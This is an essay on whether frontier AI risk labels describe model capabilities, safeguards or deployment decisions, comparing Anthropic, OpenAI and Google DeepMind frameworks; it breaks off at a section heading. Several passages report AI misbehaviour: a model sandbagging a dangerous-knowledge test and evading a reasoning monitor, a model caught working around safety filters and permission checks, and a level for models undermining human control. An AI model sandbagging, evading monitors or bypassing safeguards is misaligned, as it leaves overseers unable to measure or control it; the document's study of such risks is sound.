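# What frontier AI risk labels describe: models, safeguards or deployments

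## Three different statements behind one label

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its strongest models and what protections it will apply if it finds them. The three main frameworks come from Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each company has its own labels for the results. Anthropic uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI uses High and Critical capability, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

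These policies deal with catastrophes and leave everyday faults, such as wrong answers or offensive text, to other rules. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. All three companies check whether their models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and whether they could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks.

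The first frameworks date from 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits the idea to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and first proposed the frameworks as "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits, dates its own first version to December 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. The UK government also encouraged this approach. After leading companies made safety commitments in July 2023, it advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California and the European Union have since made rules on the same subject. OpenAI (2026) addresses those rules in a separate document while keeping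 the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

For the first couple of years the labels caused little trouble, because the models were too weak for the distinctions to matter. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. For a model that falls short of every threshold, one test result settles everything: the model cannot do the damage, so it needs no special protection, so the company can release it. Once a model crosses a threshold, that chain breaks into separate statements:

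1. The model can do X. This is a capability finding.
2. The company must apply, or has applied, protections of standard Y. This is a safeguard standard.
3. The company approves this use or this release. This is a deployment decision.

All three statements appear in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about a model then close to release. OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release and planned to make Astra available soon, with the most advanced cybersecurity work open at first only to a group of testers. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as both the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A headline that read "Astra is Critical" would convey the capability finding but omit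 the judgment about safeguards and the release plan.

### Models, weights and deployments

A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little. Developers save many snapshots during training, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts these as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and remove any refusal behavior the developer trained into it.

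Safeguards therefore come in two kinds. Limits on use apply to people who reach the model through the developer's own service, and include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block an exchange, monitoring, identity checks and bans. Security measures, such as strict access controls and encryption, aim to keep the model's weights from being copied or altered. Google calls the first kind deployment mitigations and the second security mitigations.

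Deployment means putting a model to use, whether or not the public has access to it. Google distinguishes between general releases, small private releases to particular outside groups, and internal deployment to its own employees. It identifies some internal uses as high-risk, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes a similar division by stage. The company keeps models in sealed-off environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely for internal deployment, and adds protections against misuse at scale for outside users.

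Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in tests. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on an exam about pathogens, regardless of its ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps). Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, for some of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI still treats a test result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model, because elicitation methods keep improving.

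### What makes each statement true

A capability finding is a claim about the model's weights. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. If doubt remains, the company can add slower work, such as laboratory studies, attacks by human experts, and assessments by outside testers. The automated results go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, decides whether the model has reached the threshold. No single score determines the decision, and the group also considers how sound the tests were.

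Very little can undo a true finding of this kind. A filter cannot, since the ability is still there behind it. Nor can a rival's release: OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools people had in 2021, and Google measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI, so the spread of other capable models does not shrink the result. It would take a change to the weights, for instance training that erases the dangerous knowledge, and that produces something the company has to test afresh. (Awkwardly for the scheme, OpenAI lists this kind of erasure among its possible safeguards, so the border between ability and protection is not perfectly clean.)

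A company can change its mind about which level a model has reached. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by 1 September, after further tests, it had concluded that the model had reached that level. A company can also change the threshold. In July, after internal discussion of hard cases, Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated research in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Such a change can make an earlier finding no longer apply, even if nobody has learned anything new about the model.

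A safeguard standard concerns the protections around a model, and a statement about one can mean two things. It can mean that a company must apply certain protections, which follows from its framework and its view of the model's abilities and requires no inspection. It can also mean that the company has applied the protections and that they work. This is a claim about running systems, and the evidence for it is very different from a test of the model's abilities. OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak (a prompt or technique that defeats them), and how many accounts a tester can open without being caught. These results go into a Safeguards Report with an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains once the protections are working. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the protections are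 enough.

OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the protected model, but it dropped this approach in 2025 and called it flawed. A low score on such a test could come from a weak model or from a strong filter, and the two require opposite responses when someone finds a way around the filter. Astra shows that a model can become more capable while also refusing more harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ability to find and exploit software flaws had also increased sharply.

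Claims about safeguards can also become false much more easily than claims about ability. A new jailbreak can falsify them overnight, and so can theft of the model's weights, because the filters and monitors stay on the company's servers. The required safeguards can change as well. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its own protections remain stronger than the other developer's.

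A deployment decision takes effect when someone with the authority makes it, and evidence bears on whether it was wise. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. They receive the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation but can also decide without it, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that rely on it. Google assigns the judgment to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it.

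Deployment decisions also depend on factors that the other two statements don't cover. Google considers how large the release is and what rival models already offer. Anthropic considers whether the benefits justify the risks. An approval ends when the company withdraws it, but it can also become outdated when the product changes. At OpenAI, letting customers retrain a model or publishing its weights can make the earlier reports inapplicable, in which case the review starts again.

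### One set of weights, three offers

Suppose a company trains a model and finds that it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a known biological weapon. The company wants to deploy the same weights in three ways. The public would get a chat service whose filters block detailed questions about pathogens. Vaccine researchers who pass an identity check would get a version with most of those filters off, and their activity would be logged. The company's own staff would use the model with no biology filters on a monitored internal network.

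The capability finding is the same for all three groups because it describes the most the model's weights can do, not what a particular user will see. If the model refuses to answer a member of the public's question about pathogens, that doesn't refute the finding. The security of the weights is also the same, as long as one well-guarded store serves all three groups. The limits on use differ for each group, and so does the evidence that they suffice. For the public service, the company has to show that its filters hold up under attack. For the researchers, much more depends on the quality of the vetting, and for staff, on access rules and monitoring. The company therefore has three decisions to make, and it might approve the public service and the researchers' version but refuse its own engineers' request to let the model run experiments unattended.

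Suppose a hobbyist publishes a prompt that gets past the public filters. The claim that the public service is adequately protected becomes false, and the company may suspend the service. The researchers can carry on because they never relied on those filters, and the finding about the model is unchanged.

If testers used better scaffolding to discover that the model can also design a new pathogen, the finding would change for everyone. The company would need stronger protections in all three places and would have to reopen every approval, even though the filters' code had not changed. If the chief executive cancelled the public service because it cost too much to run, that one decision would change, but the finding and the safeguards would not.

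The label for such a model depends on what the label describes. If it describes the finding, one label covers all three offers. If it describes protections, the public service and the researchers' version could have different labels even though they run on the same weights. If it describes approvals, each offer would have its own label and the model itself would have none.

Anthropic sells something very close to this. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, share the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos relaxes for vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's system card gives a single capability finding for both, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to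 make a new one. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model, and in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs it caught the model doing things like working around safety filters or broken permission checks.

Even here, Anthropic's terms are inconsistent, describing Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one passage and "no safeguards" in another. The difference matters a good deal to someone judging whether the vetted release is safe, but hardly at all to someone choosing which version to run a capability test on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the company kept the arrangement in November, with one underlying model available to all users as Fable and by application as Mythos.

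### What each company's label names

The table below follows Anthropic's framework of July 2026, Google's of April 2026 and OpenAI's of April 2025. OpenAI's entry is the least settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices, which it wants to build toward safety cases. These are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. None of the three companies uses its label to name an approval.

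| Company | Label | What the label names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level (ASL) | The level of protections now in place for existing models |
| OpenAI | High, Critical | Thresholds of dangerous capability |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level (CCL) | A capability level that may heighten the risk of severe harm if nothing reduces it |

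## The view that a label describes what a model can do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tie their labels to ability, with good reason. A developer can test what a model can do before anyone outside the company has used it, while the results can still change its plans. Testing also has to come early because developers can't choose protections against a danger that nobody has described. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies tend to share the intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities. That aim makes sense only if a model has an ability whether or not a particular user can access it.

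Adding filters to a model does not change what it can do. In the change log to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. If a dangerous model's label fell each time its filters improved, the label would no longer show what the model could do without them, and people would find out when the filters failed.

Someone who stole a model would get its full ability and none of its safeguards, so Google recommends a level of security for each of its Critical Capability Levels. It borrows the numbering from RAND, an American research organization, whose security levels correspond to different classes of attacker. For a model that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus defenses against insiders and well-resourced groups other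 than states. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4. Google also considers who is likely to attempt the theft and how much innovation would be lost to tighter security, but not how often its public chatbot refuses dangerous questions.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI gives High and Critical labels in only three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category. There must be a plausible causal path from the AI to harm, and the harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability with tests that closely track the danger. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those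 available in 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The requirement that OpenAI can measure the ability fits the capability view closely, because a label then exists only where a test can support it. Among the areas that don't meet the criteria, OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a second list, the Research Categories, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion, another such area, from the framework in April 2025.

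High and Critical have general meanings that apply in all three categories. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which means they make known kinds of attack easier or more common. Critical capabilities carry a real risk of opening "a qualitatively new threat vector", a route to harm without a close precedent. The first version of the framework also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its procedures. A model below High now has no label.

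The cybersecurity thresholds use two technical terms. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defenses) or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

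A model can reach Critical in two ways. With tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. Or, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at High by this standard in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

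In biology and chemistry, High means that a model can meaningfully help a novice (someone with a basic relevant technical background) make a known threat. Critical means that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities class as most dangerous. A model would also be Critical if it could run the whole engineering process for a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

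In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than any human research scientist, or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI could sustain for several months.

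These definitions date from April 2025 and still appear to be in force. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses the same three categories and uses High and Critical. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

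### From test scores to a designation

Once the Safety Advisory Group has a Capabilities Report, it can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much work it takes to get from a set of scores to that decision.

To assess High capability in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. It believes that a lack of such knowledge, especially the kind people learn at the bench and rarely write down, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. It based the indicative thresholds on the performance of human experts. On the virology test, for instance, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score.

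| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column follows the capability view. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on ability. On the test of unwritten knowledge, this adjustment moves Astra from well below the threshold to comfortably above it. However, training a model to refuse more can raise its adjusted score without changing what it knows, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps on some of these tests to this effect. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested a pre-release version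 of Astra, excluded refused questions instead.

Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four tests, although OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High.

The tests for the Critical level in biology measure the danger less directly, using stand-ins for the ability to design new pathogens. Among other things, OpenAI asked Astra to predict how mutations would affect a well-studied human protein and how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve alongside its host. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, and its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It describes setting three of them as "difficult", and for those it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

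In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. The score overstated Astra's ability, because in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

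The company's experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI reported in its September 1 announcement that the model built a chain of exploits that let it run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. This is strong evidence, and much closer to the real danger than any multiple-choice exam. Still, the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and these results cover only a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. It is reasonable to expect that Astra could break others, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software, but OpenAI had to infer this from the tests before it could apply the label.

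### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google identifies the main foreseeable paths through which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for such a path to work. A model that lacks any of these capabilities stays below the level, however strong it is elsewhere. Reaching the level doesn't mean a model will ever contribute to an attack, since an attack also requires people who want to carry it out.

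Google formally defines critical capability levels (CCLs) as levels at which, "absent mitigation measures", models may pose heightened risk of severe harm. A CCL therefore describes the risk a model would pose without protections, much as a "flammable" label on a can remains true when the can is in a fireproof cabinet. Google calls this inherent risk, and compares a model with the CCLs when assessing it. It then applies protections and estimates the residual risk. Because the comparison comes before the protections, a model at a CCL may pose very little danger once they are in place.

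Google assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for small releases to trusted testers. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations" based on the particular threats Google has identified. Testers give the model scaffolding and extra computing power to approximate the systems people will probably build with it. Google sets alert thresholds somewhat below each critical capability level (CCL). It can also draw on expert opinion, outside evaluations and monitoring of models already in use.

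Google gives later versions of the same model a lighter check. After post-training, which refines a model once its basic training is complete, Google compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and Google judges that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. So even the decision to run the tests again depends partly on a judgment about risk.

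Under the misuse definitions, a model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is help beyond what the actors would have had without generative AI. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale.

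In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs, for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. It has set two so far, one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. The CBRN level covers the same actors as the CCL and similar scenarios, but with less harm. Stealth and situational awareness refers to a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its surroundings. A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that, without further protections, the model would significantly undermine human control. Before April, a model just short of a CCL could fall outside the main process. Google now assesses the remaining risk at the lower level too, in proportion to the smaller harm, but asks for a full safety case only at a CCL.

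### Judgments inside the definitions

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes feats that testers can ask a model to attempt, such as breaking into a hardened system. Google's cyber CCL describes additional expected harm, which no test of a model can observe directly. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds and by the damage a success would do.

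The expected harm a model adds depends on how many groups try to misuse it, as well as on what the model can do. Suppose ten groups attempt a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A model that raises the chance to 3% raises the toll to 3,000, adding 2,000 expected deaths. If only one group makes the attempt, the same model adds 200. Laboratory tests can help estimate the chance of success, but they don't measure the number of groups, which analysts have to estimate or build into the reference scenarios.

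Someone then has to decide whether 200 expected deaths, or 2,000, amounts to severe harm. The glossary in Google's framework defines neither "severe" nor "significant". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, broadly welcomes the update but points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in which of these words they use. It adds that Google does not explain how it would tell the two kinds of harm apart in practice. The review also calls the stealth level "notably vague", with no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached it, even though it is arguably the most important of the new levels to get right.

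The framework leaves the reviewer's question open. It comes closest to an answer where Google writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that Google's assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. This fairly describes the field, but if Google reported that a model had reached the lower CBRN level and not the higher one, an outsider could not check the claim against anything in the text.

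OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm, but its thresholds are still open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to version 2, describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one but still expresses moderate worry about "the thresholds, especially for cyber". People could disagree about what counts as "reasonably hardened" or as "meaningful" help. The baselines also differ. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021 and research assistance against the working habits of 2024, while its High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "existing" bottlenecks and names no year. Read literally, that wording makes the threshold change over time, because this year's model can't remove a bottleneck that last year's models already removed.

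Even where a definition is clear, a test result can be misleading because a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are not evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra did try to sandbag covertly, the company probably couldn't reliably catch it.

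Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, each question had five options and only one right answer, but the testers didn't want the model to know there was only one. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a variable name left in the software. Success is still generally better evidence than failure, because a model that breaks into a hardened browser has shown that it can, while one that fails may be weak, badly prompted or deliberately holding back. Where testers suspect such holding back, known as sandbagging, the Preparedness Framework calls for a test method that overcomes it or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

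These judgments mean that a capability label is not a direct measurement. They are a weaker objection to the view that the label describes what a model can do, because they concern how much harm would follow, who would cause it and what those people could have done without the model. None of them depends on the quality of the company's filters. A High or Critical designation is still a conclusion about the model's abilities, but people reach it by weighing test results against a scenario for how harm might happen.

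### A label for each domain

A capability label must also specify a domain. OpenAI assigned Astra three different results when it released the model in September 2026. It gave each of the model's two November successors a separate result in each category, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| Model | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
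|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |

Calling GPT-6 Astra "a High model" would be accurate for biology and chemistry, but it would understate the model's cybersecurity abilities and overstate its capacity for self-improvement. Calling it "a Critical model" would reflect its most serious result, but could suggest to a worried reader that it can design new pathogens, which OpenAI's tests did not find. Any single label based on the highest result would be the same for both GPT-6.2 models, even though they differ in how much they could speed up AI research. That difference matters a good deal to anyone worried about the pace of AI development, but hardly at all to a hospital worried about cyberattacks.

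The same word also means different things in different columns. High in biology means that a novice could get real help with a weapon. High in self-improvement means that OpenAI's researchers are working as though each had a good engineer helping them. This harms nobody directly, but OpenAI regards it as an early sign that AI may be starting to speed up its own progress. Levels from different columns therefore can't be added or averaged.

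Even a label for a single risk category can cover more than the tests do. OpenAI has one category for biological and chemical weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests because the potential harm is greater. It uses those tests as indicators for the whole category, so when it designates a model High in that category, the evidence about chemical weapons is largely indirect.

A model may lack a label only because the company's framework has no category for that risk. Google has a CCL for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had no such category since it dropped persuasion, so no OpenAI model can be rated High or Critical for manipulation under it, however persuasive the model is. But OpenAI does set risk tiers for harmful manipulation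 in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document it wrote for regulators, so a model with no manipulation rating under the Preparedness Framework could still have one there.

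## The view that a label describes safeguards

Someone who learns that a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon will probably ask what stops it from doing so. A capability label doesn't show this, because it leaves out the filters. Most people only use the protected version of a model, so how well the protections work matters more to them than what the model could do without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says of AI in general that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

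Labeling safeguards also has practical advantages. If a company publishes a named standard, an auditor can check the company's safeguards against it, for example whether a filter screens conversations about pathogens or whether one employee can copy the weights without a colleague's approval. The company can tighten the standard as attackers improve, and it can apply the standard before it knows whether a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Capability tests are often inconclusive, but a company's claim that it protects a model to a given standard stays true whatever later tests show.

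Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) fit this view better than any other company's labels, though they didn't fit it at first.

### How ASL came to mean protections

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) used "ASL" for both models and safety measures. It defined ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe" but show early signs of the abilities needed for one. In a footnote to the term "ASL-2" in that definition, Anthropic explained that it intends the levels to refer primarily to "a specific set of safety measures", and that "ASL-3 model" is a colloquial way of saying that a model's abilities merit ASL-3 measures.

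The rest of the document mostly follows the sentence rather than the footnote. Anthropic classified its model Claude 2 as ASL-2. The entries for protective measures at ASL-1 read "None", so that label can only describe a type of model, such as a chess program. A model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of autonomous self-replication. Anthropic stated the capability view as plainly as OpenAI's or Google's framework does, writing that ASL-3 should describe the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not its safety features stopped it from answering. It reasoned that someone with the weights could almost certainly train those refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

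In October 2024, Anthropic limited the term "AI Safety Level" to safeguards in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the change log, the term "now refers to groups of technical and operational safeguards", whereas it "previously also referred to models". The policy used "Capability Threshold" for the level of ability at which Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, and "Required Safeguards" for the standard it then had to meet.

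The split let Anthropic match protections to particular abilities. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for both deployment and security if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, nuclear or similar weapons. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic required only the ASL-3 security protections, plus a written case explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. A single grade for the whole model could not have expressed that difference. In the same update, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level ahead of time, since thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels.

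With version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining future levels as lists of controls and moved what remained of the scheme into an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". The appendix remains in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and appears to be the latest. There, Anthropic explains that it still uses ASLs to distinguish between "present" levels of protection, those it maintains for existing models, but that it has found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of ability.

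There is therefore no longer an ASL-4 for a model to reach. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, that the policy no longer includes the ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had never clearly defined.

### What the ASL-3 standards require

Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, describes the two ASL-3 standards in detail. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers use of the model, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of its weights.

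To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it mainly had in mind attackers with fairly modest resources and expertise who wanted a chemical or biological weapon. Expert testers had to attack the system and show that such people were highly unlikely to consistently get information from it that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. The word "consistently" allows for an occasional leak. Anthropic set no pass mark for these tests, because the right mark would depend partly on how well it monitored the system and how quickly it could respond to a jailbreak.

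Anthropic also had to map the likely threats, build several layers of defense so that one could catch what another missed, and fix jailbreaks promptly. It had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range. Anthropic could give vetted users a version with weaker filters if other controls, such as background checks and logging, provided equivalent assurance. The same criteria applied when a partner company ran the model on its own systems.

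A non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, shows what the layers might look like. Under the plan, classifiers, AI models trained to recognize dangerous content, scan each prompt and score the answer as the main model writes it. A slower system reviews conversations in stages: a model that needs little compute picks out suspicious ones, and a stronger model examines them. If a new jailbreak turns up, Anthropic patches it, retrains the classifiers and passes unclear cases to human reviewers.

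The security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. It called for tight access controls, checks on the software and hardware used in development, constant monitoring and independent testing. Anthropic expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on this. The 2024 plan includes fake model weights to lure intruders and regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. The table shows which attackers Anthropic included.

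| Kind of attacker | Inside the ASL-3 Security Standard | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| States | Broad campaigns using untargeted techniques | Programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees | Those with no access to systems that process the weights | Those who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

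Anthropic left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. A state that already employs weapons scientists gains little from a model that is dangerous mainly because it can teach novices.

The row on employees changed on May 14, 2025, when version 2.2 took effect. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The employees best placed to copy the weights therefore fell outside the standard.

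Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued in the change log that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (one that defeats the safeguards broadly) is more likely than theft to give them that access. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought those employees hardly affected the risk. For automated AI research, its main worry was a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

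The point about jailbreaks is plausible. The small number of potential thieves is less reassuring, because a single employee who posted the file online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic also narrowed the security standard just before it had to decide whether its own security met that standard. It applied ASL-3 protections to a model for the first time later that month.

### What "ASL-3 model" can mean

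Since October 2024, "ASL-3 model" has been at best shorthand for "a model protected under ASL-3". The longer phrase is clumsy, but it makes clear that ASL-3 refers to the safeguards around the model, so the label would no longer apply to the weights if someone stole them.

The shorthand also hides differences in ability. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that can stand in for the few hundred specialists in the world who could develop new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic plans to give these models protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 that cover a wider range of uses. One "ASL-3 model" might therefore help a science graduate copy a known weapon, while another could help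 a well-funded team design a new one. The phrase also does not indicate whether Anthropic found the ability in its tests or only failed to rule it out.

Anthropic caused much of the confusion over whether its levels describe models or safeguards. In 2023 it modeled them loosely on the biosafety levels (BSLs) that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials. A biosafety level describes a laboratory's precautions, and biologists grade microbes on a separate scale of risk groups. People still talk about "BSL-4 viruses", though, and Anthropic made the same mistake in its first policy when it wrote that the highest biosafety levels "include specific dangerous pathogens". Unlike biologists, Anthropic used a single term for both the safeguards and the models until October 2024, so a journalist who took it for a grade of model had read the policy correctly.

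People also still read labels the old way because it often leads to the right answer. Under version 2.2, stronger standards applied to more capable models, so ASL-3 protections were decent evidence that Anthropic thought a model might be dangerous. But that evidence was about the company's beliefs and caution. A developer could put ASL-3 protections on a weak model out of nervousness, or carelessly release a much stronger model with hardly any.

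### One name, changing contents

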